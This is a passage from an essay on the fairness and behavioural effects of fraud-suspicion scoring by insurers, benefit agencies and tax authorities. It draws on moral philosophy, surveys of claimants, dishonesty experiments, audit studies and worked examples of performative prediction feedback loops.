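One common reply is that checking everyone insults no one. The philosopher Katerina Hadjimatheou defends this view in *The Relative Moral Risks of Untargeted and Targeted Surveillance*, arguing that suspicion stigmatises people by marking them out as likely to have broken a rule they ought to follow. Speed cameras don't do this, because they watch every driver, and only drivers can speed. If the authorities investigated the owners of a certain kind of car for tax evasion, they would be singling those owners out, even if owning that car was a good indicator of evasion.

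She also distinguishes what happens to a person from the reason for it. When the police listen to a suspect's phone calls, they also hear his family, who lose as much privacy as a suspect would even though the police do not suspect them.

By this standard, an insurer that asks every claimant for the original photo files insults none of them. Random control samples are nearly as easy to defend, since the Swedish agency can truthfully tell a parent that it picked her case at random. But the agency also asked her employer whether she had been off work, and the employer may not know that her case was picked at random.

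The investigator phones only the people whom the software flags, though a company might argue that its scoring is harmless because it covers every claim. Duff also finds checks on everyone easier to accept than selective ones, which he says raise the further question of whether the selection criteria are appropriate. He adds that this depends on more than whether the criteria pick out the people most likely to be dangerous. A firm therefore cannot settle the question by showing that its score is accurate.

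Checking everyone also burdens more honest people. In the worked example, the insurer would have to check all 98,000 honest claimants, 20 times the 4,900 its system flagged. Hadjimatheou accepts that untargeted surveillance intrudes on far more innocent people, though usually less on each. Checking everyone is reasonable if the insurer asks each claimant for a photo file, but not if it interviews them about their debts.

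Some people will feel accused even when everyone is checked. The British Athletes Commission objected that random or blanket drug tests in the 2012 Olympic village would make athletes feel like criminals. Hadjimatheou recommends telling them that nobody suspects them, and she gives less moral weight to hurt feelings that have no reasonable basis.

### Being disbelieved

The driver may mind the disbelief more than the delay. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker argued that a listener wrongs a speaker by giving her word less credit than it deserves because of prejudice about who she is. One of her main examples is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where the jury disbelieves Tom Robinson because he is black.

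Honest claimants and cheats both say they are telling the truth, so an investigator can fairly give that assurance alone little credit. But a claimant also gives details he can check, such as the location of a bollard she says she hit. If he ignores those details because her fraud-risk score is high, he gives her less credit than she deserves.

Fricker's account applies only partly here, because it requires prejudice, and an accurate score is not a prejudice. It better fits the Swedish model of 2017, which flagged error-free women more often than error-free men. Whatever caused the difference, these women got less credit than their record deserved. Fricker also discusses people whom nobody asks, because listeners have discounted their word in advance. The drivers whom Uber deactivated without hearing their side were in a similar position.

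Some philosophers think a belief alone can wrong a person. *How can beliefs wrong* (2020) starts from the observation that our self-esteem depends partly on what others think of us, so their judgements can do us justice or injustice. Someone who thinks others are inferior because of their race insults them even if he behaves correctly and they never find out. *Doxastic wrongs, non-spurious generalizations and particularized beliefs* argues that such a belief need not be false or unflattering to wrong someone.

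*There is no such thing as doxastic wrongdoing* takes the opposite side. One of its examples is a woman whose partner concludes that she has started drinking again. On this view, the partner may wrong her by leaving, and a bad attitude behind the belief may wrong her too, but the belief itself does not.

Judging suspicion scoring seldom requires deciding whether suspicion alone can wrong an honest person. A score of 71 is not a belief, and some philosophers who accept that beliefs can wrong people make an exception for mere probabilities, because only a belief treats the question as settled. Insurers also act on their suspicions by delaying payments and sending investigators, so people can condemn a groundless check whether or not they think suspicion alone wrongs anyone. The two sides would disagree mainly about a company that suspects a customer, keeps this to itself and treats her like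 everyone else.

Rima Basu (2019), in *Radical moral encroachment*, argues that the amount of evidence needed to justify a belief can rise with the moral stakes, including the risk of wronging the person it is about. Sarah Moss, in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), similarly holds that someone who draws a conclusion about a person from statistics often has a moral duty to keep in mind that the person may be an exception. Renée Bolinger adds that generalisations about demographic groups expose the same people to the same mistake repeatedly, which makes each mistake more serious.

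Critics can object that moral stakes are a reason to act cautiously but not to be less confident in a belief. This distinction matters little for an insurer, because either way it needs more evidence before it acts. If Bolinger is right, ten false flags on one person do more harm than ten spread over ten people.

### The right to be an exception

In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022), the computer scientists Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan defend a right for the exceptions Moss describes. They note that every rule learned from data fits some people badly, through no fault of theirs. Nobody can identify these people in advance, since anyone who could would correct the rule. Cen and Raghavan conclude that a decision-maker should not presume that the rule fits the person being judged, and should inflict serious harm only when sufficiently confident that the person is not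 an exception.

The more harm a decision can do, the more care the decision-maker owes the person it affects. Cen and Raghavan accept a landlord's no-pets clause, although some pets do no damage. At the other extreme, they cite a 1976 US Supreme Court ruling that the death penalty could not be imposed by a fixed rule, without considering the individual offender. Between these extremes, they would look at how far the decision reflects the individual, how uncertain it is and how much harm it does. They connect the right to be an exception with dignity, in the sense of respect for each person's particularity. The right does not guarantee a favourable decision, and the person does not have to prove that the rule was wrong about her.

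In the worked example of fraud screening, most of the people the investigator phones are honest, and the cheats are the exceptions. An insurer in that position can't defend harsh treatment by saying that its system is usually right.

Adding more signals doesn't necessarily treat a person as an individual either. Sift's 16,000 signals could place a customer in a very small group of similar strangers without revealing why she did something. Cen and Raghavan note that a person can be an exception because the model cannot observe the relevant fact. A Dutch student who rented a room near her parents because her mother was ill would be an example. DUO would not have learned of the illness by measuring the distance between their homes more precisely, but the student could have explained it in a sentence.

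Cen and Raghavan also accept the objection that human adjusters rely on averages too, but point out that software repeats the same mistake quickly, while humans make more varied mistakes. For example, one employer may dislike a CV that the next one likes. This is a good reason to worry more about software that many firms share, but it does not show that a single flag from software is worse than a person's hunch.

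Hunches have a poor record. Hadjimatheou quotes the campaign group Liberty, which reported that when British police had a counter-terrorism power to search people without reasonable suspicion, as few as 0.6% of these searches in 2008/9 led to an arrest. She does not think a hunch is an objective ground for singling someone out. By the same reasoning, a claims handler who suspects a customer because he dislikes her manner can wrong her as much as a bad model can. If a company replaced its staff's hunches with a tested score based on conduct, it might wrong fewer people.

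The most serious reply is that unchecked fraud wrongs people too, since honest customers end up paying for it. An insurer that pays every claim without investigation treats nobody fairly. This justifies a good deal of suspicion, but the insurer may still owe something to the honest people it suspects. Duff makes this point about defendants whom a court detains before trial. He writes that detention may sometimes be necessary, but it infringes the presumption of innocence, so the state owes them compensation. He does not say this about ordinary bail conditions, which he thinks defendants can fairly be required to accept.

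An investigator's phone call seems more like a bail condition, and months without a benefit seem more like detention. Even so, compensating people for the call would be cheap. If the insurer in the worked example sent £50 to each of the 4,900 honest claimants it flagged, the payments would cost £245,000. The average motor fraud that British insurers detected in 2025 was worth about £12,000, so the 1,600 frauds the system caught would be worth about £19 million. The payments would be about 1.3% of that.

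### How people regard being scored

Surveys can show which features of suspicion people mind, and whether the people most exposed to it see it differently from everyone else. They can't settle whether suspicion is wrong, because people sometimes accept unfair treatment and resent fair treatment.

An early study by Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, began with interviews of 19 people in a small British city. Each read 15 short cases in which a computer had decided against somebody. The cases concerned loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and bank accounts frozen on suspicion of money laundering. Eight of the 19 had had their own accounts frozen.

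The paper's title comes from a participant's comment on an employee whose chance of success the computer had put at 20%. Others complained that there was no room to negotiate, or that it was unfair to judge someone by comparing them with other people. Some minded less when the computer used a person's own record, and one agreed with refusing a loan to an applicant who already had debts. Another accepted a judgment based on other people's records, agreeing that young men should pay more for car insurance because they have more accidents.

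Binns and colleagues then ran two online studies. In the first, 325 people each saw 12 cases with one style of explanation or none, and the style made little difference to how fair they found the decisions. In the second, 65 people compared four explanations of the same decision about a loan or car insurance. They rated an explanation that cited a similar past customer as less fair than one that showed how the applicant's own figures would have to change to get a different decision. This is some evidence that people dislike being judged by their likeness to others, at least when they can compare it with an alternative. The cases were fictional, the interviews took place in an affluent university city, and neither study tested attitudes to current AI.

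The best evidence on people who depend on such decisions comes from benefit systems. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In the first two surveys, participants rated their preference between a public servant and an AI program that was faster but wrongly rejected more claims, from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). In the American version, the public servant took eight weeks, and the program was one to six weeks faster with 5% to 30% more wrongful rejections. Some participants answered for themselves, while others predicted the other group's answers, with claimants predicting for non-claimants and vice versa.

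| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 987 | 1,462 |
| Share who claimed benefits | 20% | 48% |
| Extra wrongful rejections accepted for a decision one week sooner | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| How much less willing claimants were to choose the program | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| How far non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |
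| How far claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness | 4.8 points | 0.9 points |

Claimants were more reluctant than non-claimants in every combination of speed and error, though the differences were modest on a scale of 100. In Britain, non-claimants misjudged claimants even though the researchers paid for accurate predictions, while the claimants' own small error could have been due to chance. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits in the past or knew a claimant did not make noticeably better predictions. This should worry any agency whose managers set a threshold by imagining how they would feel as claimants.

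In the third survey, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave errors nearly as much weight as non-claimants did, but gave speed only about half as much. People who live on a benefit may have less use for a quick decision if it is wrong, though the survey does not show why.

In Britain, people slightly preferred a public servant even when the program was just as fast and accurate, with an average answer of 45.4. Telling them that claimants could appeal to a human made no statistically significant difference to their choices. The Max Planck Society's summary, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), is a little more hopeful, reporting that this information slightly increased trust.

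These surveys asked about wrongful rejections, not suspicion itself, so they are only indirect evidence about dignity. An earlier version of the paper, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), dates the first two surveys to February and September 2022. Both took place before the release of ChatGPT, and opinions of AI may have changed since. Insurance customers may also differ from benefit claimants, because they can often choose another company.

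Finns were very tolerant of false positives in a survey about travel surveillance. For *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, Wernick, Medlar and colleagues (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 1,550 adults in April 2023. Each participant read a scenario in which a computer flagged some of the 200 passengers on a plane or ferry as possible criminals. The police looked through the flagged passengers' personal information, stopped the real threats and let the others board. The number of false alarms varied from 1 to 30. Participants then chose whether to prioritize catching criminals, even with more false alarms, or protecting innocent passengers' privacy.

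The researchers treated each answer as a bound. Someone who saw ten false alarms and still chose to catch criminals would presumably accept more than ten, and someone who chose privacy would accept fewer. They estimated from these bounds that people would accept about 26 false alarms among 200 air passengers (12.9%) and 22 among 200 ferry passengers (11.1%). If one of the 200 air passengers were a real threat, 26 false alarms would mean that about 4% of alarms were correct.

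Varying the number of real threats in the story between none and four had no detectable effect on people's answers. So they do not seem to have weighed the innocent passengers against the criminals caught. An insurer weighs, or should weigh, such harms and benefits when it chooses a threshold.

I don't think the result justifies insurers flagging one honest customer in eight. Finns have unusually high trust in their police, and only 2.1% of the sample said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland. Wernick and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought of false alarms as something that happens to other people, which fits the British finding that non-claimants misjudge claimants. The innocent passengers in the story also boarded on time and never learned that the police had looked at their records.

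### What makes suspicion heavier or lighter

Theory and surveys agree most about the effect of singling people out. Hadjimatheou expects it to hurt most among equals, as when a school searches only some pupils' bags. In the Finnish survey, people were less likely to feel that the state distrusted them when the screening was for flights than when it was for ferries. Wernick and colleagues think that air passengers have got used to surveillance. Also, few air passengers can think that security staff have picked them out personally.

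According to Hadjimatheou, suspicion is worse when it is public, and more so if the witnesses matter to the suspect. A parent whose employer and preschool both receive questions about her claim therefore has more to lose than one whose claim an official checks against a database. Suspicion is also worse when the suspected act is more serious or the check is more intrusive. It is worse to be a suspected paedophile, like the father whose account Google closed, than a suspected cheat at cards, and worse to have a house searched than a bag.

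Secrecy spares an honest person humiliation, which may be partly why the Finns accepted so many false alarms, but it also prevents her from correcting a mistake. The best check is probably one that outsiders don't hear about but the suspect can answer. The same records that raise a suspicion can sometimes end it, as when an employer's data show that a parent really was off work. Hadjimatheou (2017) similarly argues that reforms could help police surveillance protect people already under suspicion.

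On Duff's account, suspicion is tolerable only if it ends, so the insurer has to do more than pay the driver. If it keeps the flag on her file and counts it against her next claim, it has not fully cleared her. None of the surveys measured how people feel about long suspicion. But claimants cared less about speed than others did, which suggests that an agency should not accept more mistakes to shorten the wait.

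Hadjimatheou thinks that explanation and civility lighten suspicion, and Duff's argument for compensation suggests that an apology may sometimes be due too. None of these surveys covered whether an apology helps. If the date on the driver's photo caused the flag, the insurer could easily apologize, explaining what had looked wrong and that her answer had settled it. But if the flag came from her district, the insurer would have to tell her, to be honest, that it had doubted her because of where she lives.

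## How being suspected changes what honest people do

The driver with the dented bumper will probably make another claim, and the investigator's questions may affect how she handles it. She may add £300 to the claim to make up for the trouble she had last time. She may move to another insurer, or decide that a scratched door isn't worth a second interview. She may learn which details get claims flagged and avoid them. Or she may become so wary of investigators that her honest answers sound evasive. Any of these reactions can change the records used to train the insurer's next model.

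The best field evidence comes from tax authorities, which can compare what the same people report before and after a check. Insurers and payment firms hold similar records but seldom publish them, so the evidence on customers comes mostly from experiments, some of which use hypothetical claims.

### Cheating after a rejection

Van Der Zee, Anderson and Poppe (2016), in *When Lying Feels the Right Thing to Do*, ran three online experiments with Americans who did small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In one, presented as a language test, the 156 participants answered ten grammar questions correctly, which should have earned each a 60-cent bonus. The researchers falsely told 81 of them that they had got the last question wrong and lost the bonus. Everyone then had to define three words, for 20 cents a word, without looking anything up. One was "kench", an obsolete name for a bin sailors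 salted fish in. A pilot test had suggested that nobody would know it, so anyone who defined it correctly had almost certainly cheated.

The researchers report that 33.3% of the rejected participants behaved unethically, against 18.7% of the accepted ones. But 14 people in each group looked up the word, out of 81 rejected and 75 accepted. The difference came from 13 rejected participants who quit. The researchers counted quitting as unethical because several participants had emailed to say that they meant to start again and win the bonus. They acknowledge that others may have quit out of frustration or because they no longer trusted the site. Quitting for those reasons, after a test has wrongly marked an answer, is not clearly dishonest.

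Of the 68 rejected participants who stayed, 14 (21%) cheated, hardly more than the 19% in the accepted group. The language test is therefore better evidence that unjust rejection drives people away than that it makes them cheat.

In the other two experiments, participants imagined that a thief had taken their backpack on a European holiday, and they filed a mock insurance claim. A supposed automatic tool then accepted or rejected it. Some participants learned that their five-week trip exceeded the policy's 31-day limit. Others learned that they had been negligent with their belongings, which is a matter of opinion. They could then complain or amend the claim. The researchers counted participants as lying if they contradicted the story they had read, for example by changing their travel dates or saying they had never let the backpack out of their sight.

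| Share who falsified details | Claim accepted | Rejected for length of trip | Rejected for negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mock-claim experiment (137 people) | 0% | 14.9% | 23.4% |
| Second mock-claim experiment (176 people) | 0% | 20.0% | 29.8% |

None of the accepted claimants lied, but as the researchers point out, they had already won everything they could and had no reason to lie. Real claimants can still inflate a claim that their insurer accepts, so a fairer comparison would have let the accepted participants ask for more money too.

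People lied more often after the vague rejection than after the clear one, but the difference was not statistically significant in either experiment. Across both experiments, 28 of 104 people lied after the vague rejection and 19 of 107 lied after the clear one. If the reason for rejection made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in nine. These experiments do not show that giving clear grounds for refusing a claim prevents lying, though an insurer may have other good reasons to give them.

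In the second mock-claim experiment, half the participants did not know that an accepted claim would earn them 50 cents. They lied about as often as the others, which Van Der Zee and colleagues take as a sign that people do not lie only for money. That may be right, but participants who did not know about the money may also have been acting as they thought a real claimant would, since a claimant would naturally want to save a failed claim.

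Across both experiments, nearly four in five rejected claimants stayed honest. Their claims failed because of the policy's terms, and no one accused them of dishonesty. A flagged customer may feel that the insurer doubts her character, which could provoke her more than a rejection like theirs.

Research on dishonesty also has a poor record of reliability. In 2021 the journal PNAS retracted a 2012 paper which reported that car-insurance customers gave more honest mileage figures when they signed at the top of the form, after other researchers showed that the insurance data were fabricated. Van Der Zee and colleagues cite that paper. Their own results do not depend on it, but an insurer would be wise to wait until those results are replicated before relying on them.

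### What taxpayers report after a check

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, scores tax returns for suspicion, and experienced staff review the high-scoring ones before deciding which to check. *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?* (Beer, Kasper and colleagues, 2019) followed 2,453 self-employed people whose 2007 returns the IRS had checked. It matched them with people who had similar scores, incomes and profits, drawn from a pool of 6,922 whom the IRS had not checked, and compared how the two groups' reported incomes changed over the next three years.

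| Result of the check | Reported income one year later | Reported income three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tax due | 64% higher | 44% higher |
| No extra tax due | 15% lower | 21% lower |
| Everyone checked | 12–16% higher | no detectable change |

A taxpayer whom the IRS checked and found correct is roughly equivalent to a false positive. The second row still does not prove that suspicion turns honest people into cheats, because the true fall after one year could be anywhere from about 1% to 30%, and it has at least four possible explanations.

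A taxpayer who reports less income after an audit may resent the check and feel less bound to pay, which would be retaliation. She may have hidden some income, seen the inspector miss it and concluded that she could hide more. She may believe that the IRS is unlikely to check the same person twice. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who supposedly sheltered in fresh craters. Or she may have been honest but unsure whether she could deduct her home office, and may claim the deduction more fully now that an inspector has accepted it. In that case she is as honest as before.

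Beer and colleagues stress that people found correct include evaders the inspector missed, and that people who owed extra tax include some who had made innocent mistakes. Their matching also has a limit that more data of the same kind would not remove. Nobody knows which unchecked taxpayers a check would have found correct, so the comparison group may contain more or fewer evaders than the group found correct. They cite a 2012 British study by Gemmell and Ratto that found the same pattern after random checks. That study has the same weakness in a stronger form, because it compared both groups of checked taxpayers with a single unchecked group.

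However, there is a good deal of evidence that checks make people more honest on average. The same paper summarises studies of random tax checks in Denmark, Britain and the United States. Danish taxpayers reported more income the year after a check. The improvement lasted at least five years in Britain and three years in the United States, where people then went back to their old habits. Random checks are a good way to measure this effect because the check is the only systematic difference between people who were checked and people who weren't.

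These averages combine people who had underpaid with people who had not, so the overall effect depends on the share of each. Assuming that both groups earn the same and that the estimates in the table are right, checks raise total reported income after one year if more than about 19% of the people checked owe extra tax. After three years, the break-even share is about 32%. At the 25% precision of the worked insurance example, checks would raise reported income by about 5% after one year and lower it by about 5% after three. A tax authority with an imprecise suspicion score could therefore see good early results from a campaign that later costs it money.

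How people are checked seems to matter as well. In *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) examined about 380,000 self-employed Americans. The IRS had checked over 3,000 of them face to face and almost 14,000 by post for the tax year 2014. Face-to-face checks that began before taxpayers had filed their next return raised the tax they reported by 42% on average over two years. Postal checks with the same timing lowered it by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second, but postal checks that began after taxpayers had filed their next return raised it by 26%.

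The researchers found much the same in the four preceding years and could not explain it. They tested whether early and late letters dealt with different kinds of tax question, and rejected that explanation. They cite a survey in which most people whom the IRS had checked by post said that it had never checked them, so many recipients may not have felt suspected. The researchers also did not separate honest taxpayers from others.

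The IRS has an obvious incentive to audit by mail, because a mail audit costs $564 on average and a face-to-face audit costs $6,418. An insurer saves money in a similar way when it replaces its investigators' phone calls with automatic requests for documents. The tax results give it some reason to check how its customers behave afterwards.

Evidence about how taxpayers react to suspicion does not show how insurance customers will react. A self-employed taxpayer reports her income every year and cannot choose another tax authority, whereas a driver may claim once in ten years and can change insurer at the next renewal. The driver therefore probably has fewer chances to retaliate and an easier way to leave.

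### Reacting to distrust

A laboratory game separates the effect of showing distrust from the other effects of a check. One player, the agent, has 120 units of money and decides how many to give to another player, the principal, who receives two units for each one given. Before the agent decides, the principal may set a minimum gift. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) found that most agents gave less when the principal set one. Most of those who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

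A minimum also stops selfish agents from giving nothing. Whether the principal gained overall depended on how strict the minimum was. Fraud checks are closely similar, because they stop some cheats and may annoy everyone else.

Later experiments suggest that the annoyance is real but smaller than it first appeared. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated one version of the game and called the result an unsuccessful replication. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated two versions with 476 students in four samples. They largely confirmed that control makes some people give less, but the loss was usually too small to outweigh the benefit of control.

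They also wanted to know why their questionnaires about imaginary workplaces drew answers as resentful as those in the original study, so they ran the game with another 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they chose. In this version, the hidden costs of control did outweigh the benefits. People seem to express more resentment when doing so has no financial consequences. This is a reason to give less weight to the lying in the mock insurance claims, and perhaps to the threats that angry customers make in surveys.

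### Leaving, or never applying

Many honest people probably find leaving more natural than lying, and a customer who leaves does not harm the insurer the way a cheat would. All 13 people who quit the language test had just been unjustly rejected, and none of the accepted participants quit.

Customers making payments can leave more easily than others these systems suspect, because they need only use another card or shop. Companies that sell fraud tools publish surveys in which many customers say they would not return to a shop that had wrongly declined their payment. These companies profit from that message, and customers may forget their anger by the next sale. A shop could check by comparing how often customers return after a successful payment and after a wrongly declined one, though it would need to know which declines were mistakes.

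Withdrawal hurts people more when they depend on the money. According to Beer and colleagues, 40% of Americans whom the IRS checks by post answer neither its first notice nor the formal demand that follows. Some have no answer to give, but others may be frightened or may not understand the letter. The IRS relies heavily on such letters to check claims for the earned income tax credit, a payment to people on low wages. *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (2019), by John Guyton and colleagues, found that people were less likely to claim the credit in the years after a check. Some had probably never been entitled to it, but those who were entitled lost money in each year that the earlier check kept them from claiming.

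It is harder to study people who never apply for a benefit because they have heard what happens to claimants who make a mistake. They don't appear in any agency's records of suspected cases, so an agency that counts only complaints and appeals will miss them. The Dutch childcare affair gave later claimants good reason to be afraid.

Honest customers who leave can also distort a suspicion score, even if nobody becomes less honest. Suppose an insurer has a group of 5,000 customers who each claim once a year, including 100 cheats. Each year it wrongly flags 40% of the honest customers, and a fifth of those leave, so the group loses 8% of its honest members annually. If the cheats all stay and nobody joins, about 3,230 honest customers remain after five years, and the share of cheats has risen from 2% to 3%. The next model will correctly rate the group as riskier, but its score cannot show that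 the insurer caused the increase by driving honest customers away.

When falsely flagged people leave, the share of dishonest claimants rises substantially only if the false flags fall heavily on one group. If the 4,900 false flags in the worked example were spread evenly across the 98,000 honest claimants and a fifth of those flagged left, that share would rise only from 2% to about 2.02%.

### Learning to look trustworthy

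An honest customer who knows what a system looks for can change her behavior to seem more trustworthy. She can keep every receipt, avoid buying three things in an hour on a new account, or order one size of a dress instead of three. Researchers call the study of such adjustments strategic classification. It consists largely of theory and simulations, so there is little evidence about how many honest customers adjust or how much it burdens them. Some signals are harder to change. A student could look safer to DUO only by moving house or changing her type of education.

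When some honest people change their behaviour to avoid suspicion, those who don't can look more suspicious. Suppose that 2% of 100,000 claims are dishonest, and that 60% of honest claimants and 20% of cheats send an itemised garage invoice. Among claims without an invoice, 1,600 are dishonest and 39,200 honest, so about 4% are dishonest. Then honest claimants learn that invoices reduce suspicion, and the share who send one rises to 90%, while the share of cheats who do stays the same. Only 9,800 honest claims now arrive without an invoice, so 14% of the claims without one are dishonest. A claimant whose small garage writes its bills by hand now looks more than three times as likely to be dishonest, although she has done nothing differently.

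If 90% of cheats send invoices too, the chance falls back to 2% and invoices no longer help the insurer tell the two groups apart, though everyone now has more paperwork. The adjustment does improve the score when it is easy for honest people and hard for cheats, as when a customer proves that she owns the phone number on her account. But a professional cheat usually has more practice at adjusting than someone claiming for the first time in ten years.

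### Sounding guilty

Suspicion can also change how an honest person comes across, even if she says exactly what she would otherwise have said. In 2003 the psychologist Saul Kassin and two colleagues tested this with 52 suspects, only some of whom had carried out a mock theft. The researchers led 52 interviewers to believe either that most suspects were guilty or that most were innocent, then had them question the suspects.

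In one experiment, interviewers who expected a suspect to be guilty chose more questions that presumed guilt and pressed harder for a confession. They pressed hardest when the suspect was innocent, presumably because innocent people keep denying guilt. Other participants, who didn't know what the interviewers expected, listened to recordings and judged the suspects whose interviewers had expected guilt to be more defensive and somewhat more likely to be guilty.

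A mock theft is very different from a call about a bumper, and the interviewers had no suspicion score. But a score of 71 on the driver's file could plausibly affect her investigator the way the briefing affected the interviewers. He might ask why she *really* waited two days to report the damage, and when she bristles, write "evasive" in the file. Most of the flagged claimants in the worked example were honest, but an investigator who sees only the flag may assume the opposite.

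The investigator's note about the customer's defensiveness could stay on file after the claim is closed. If the insurer scored such notes, as Rotterdam scored its caseworkers' impressions, the defensiveness caused by the first flag would help trigger another.

### Models that change what they predict

Such notes would create a feedback loop by changing how people behave, unlike the earlier loop, which came from selective checking. Better labels would not fix it, because the behaviour itself would have changed.

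In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give a general theory of predictions that influence the outcomes they predict, which they call performative. In their example, a bank charges a borrower more interest because it expects her to default, which makes her more likely to default. Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining, so each new model is trained on data from people who reacted to the last one.

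The theory separates two properties that coincide in ordinary statistics. A model is *stable* if retraining it on the data it produced gives the same model again. A model is *optimal* if no other model, once in use, would make smaller errors on the data it produced. A company can test for stability with the data it has, but to test for optimality it would have to know how people would have behaved under models it never used. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since the data collected while it is in use never contradict it.

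Suppose an insurer covers two districts, East and West, and every customer makes one claim in spring and one in autumn. In both districts, 2% of customers pad all their claims. The rest are honest, but each one the insurer wrongly checks in spring has a one in six chance of padding her autumn claim to get even. The insurer wrongly checks three honest customers for every customer its model predicts will pad. It learns the truth about every autumn claim without troubling anybody and trains the next year's model on the results, so the labels are complete and correct.

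Since 3 × 1/6 = 0.5, the padding rate in autumn is 2% plus half the rate the model predicted. The first model, which the insurer trained on bad old data, predicts 10% in East and 2% in West.

| Year | East, predicted | East, observed | West, predicted | West, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| 2 | 7% | 5.5% | 3% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 4.75% | 3.5% | 3.75% |
| 4 | 4.75% | 4.4% | 3.75% | 3.9% |
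| Eventually | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The customers of the two districts started out identical, but after the first year the insurer finds more than twice as much padding in East as in West. People in East who were wrongly checked produced the difference. The insurer's managers would naturally make the mistake of concluding that the model had exaggerated but was right about which district to worry about.

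In the long run the false difference disappears, but the model's predicted rate of padding settles at 4%, twice what it would be if nobody provoked customers. The predictions match the actual rate exactly, so no test on the insurer's own data would find a fault. Every spring the insurer wrongly checks 12% of its customers and uses the padding to justify the checks, even though they cause half of it.

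The settled model is not the most accurate one either. A common measure of error is the average squared gap between the prediction and the outcome, counting a padded claim as 1 and an honest one as 0. By this measure, the settled model's error is about 0.038, while a model that expected no padding and led to no checks would have an error of 0.020, because fewer people would pad.

The example leaves out deterrence, so it does not show that the insurer should stop checking claims. If everyone knew that the insurer never checked, more than 2% would soon pad their claims. How much checking deterrence justifies is a separate question. No one has shown that one in six wrongly checked customers retaliates in this way. The language test suggests a lower figure, the mock claims are too artificial to provide an estimate, and the tax studies cannot separate retaliation from other motives.

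### When the loop settles

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies models of this kind in general. In its simplest case, the observed rate is *s* + *βp*, where *p* is the predicted rate, *s* is the part the model does not affect, and *β* measures how strongly people react. Retraining settles at *s*/(1 − *β*) if *β* lies between −1 and 1. In the invented example, *s* is 2% and *β* is 0.5. If one wrongly checked customer in three retaliated, *β* would be 1, and the padding rate would climb by two percentage points every year.

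If groups react differently to suspicion, an error may not fade. Suppose one in four wrongly checked customers retaliates in East, perhaps because insurers have treated the district badly before, while the rate in West stays at one in six. The padding rate then settles at 8% in East and 4% in West. The model would permanently rate East as twice as risky, based on accurate data, even though the two districts would be equally honest if customers weren't suspected. An insurer accused of bias could truthfully reply that East customers pad more claims.

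Hardt proves that shrinking the predictions keeps the feedback loop stable, even if people react very strongly. In the example, the insurer could divide each new estimate by 1.5 before using it. The prediction would then settle at 2% and the observed padding at 3%. This model underestimates padding by a third, but it causes less padding. An analyst whose bonus depended on accuracy would want to correct the prediction back to 4%.

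Hardt also shows how to measure the reaction from three successive models. The predictions for East fell from 10% to 7% to 5.5%, a drop of 3 points and then 1.5. Dividing the second drop by the first gives *β*, which is 0.5, and 7 − 0.5 × 10 gives the 2% that does not depend on the model. The insurer could calculate this without asking anyone why they padded a claim. The method works only if nothing else changes from year to year, and he notes that the ratio no longer isolates the reaction if the underlying rate drifts. Fraud rates usually do drift, since fraudsters change their methods and prices rise.

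Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if a small change in the model causes only a small change in people's behaviour and the measure of error meets certain technical conditions. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are also close to each other. The gap between them can still be too large, though, as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows with an example simple enough to check by hand.

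The model is a single number *θ* between −1 and 1, the outcome *z* that it causes is 0.75*θ*, and its error is *θ*²/2 − *θz*, where lower is better. Suppose *θ* starts at 1, which causes *z* = 0.75 and gives an error of −0.25. Retraining on *z* = 0.75 gives *θ* = 0.75, which minimizes the error on the old data but causes a new outcome of 0.56, on which the error is −0.14. The next round gives *θ* = 0.56 and an error of −0.08. Each round lowers the error on the previous round's data but raises the error in practice, until *θ* settles at 0, where the error is 0, the worst for any value of *θ*. Miller and colleagues built this example to prove that retraining can make a model worse, so it isn't evidence of how often that happens.

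Thresholds can prevent the loop from settling, because a tiny change in a score can turn an ordinary claimant into a flagged one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which the best model is 1/2 but retraining jumps between 0 and 1 forever. Deterrence could produce the same pattern in a benefit agency. Suppose that 8% of claimants in a town cheat if the agency leaves them alone and 3% if it checks them, and that the agency checks any town with a predicted rate above 5%. It checks the town, finds 3%, retrains its model and stops checking. The rate goes back to 8%, and after the next retraining the agency starts checking again. The model is wrong every year because the agency acts on it, and the town's honest claimants come under suspicion every second year.

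## What the system should aim at

The agency that checked the town every second year aimed for accurate predictions. It should have asked how much checking is needed to keep people honest, and how much that checking burdens people who would have been honest anyway. Few firms or agencies set their systems such a goal, and most choose one they can measure from their own accounts.

### What the usual goals leave out

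A firm whose only goal is to avoid fraud losses should flag every case, because an extra flag never lets more fraud through. But investigators cost money, so many firms instead aim to find as many frauds as possible per investigation. That measure counts the investigation of an honest customer only as a waste of the investigator's time. Software can make investigations almost free for the firm, but they still take up the customer's time.

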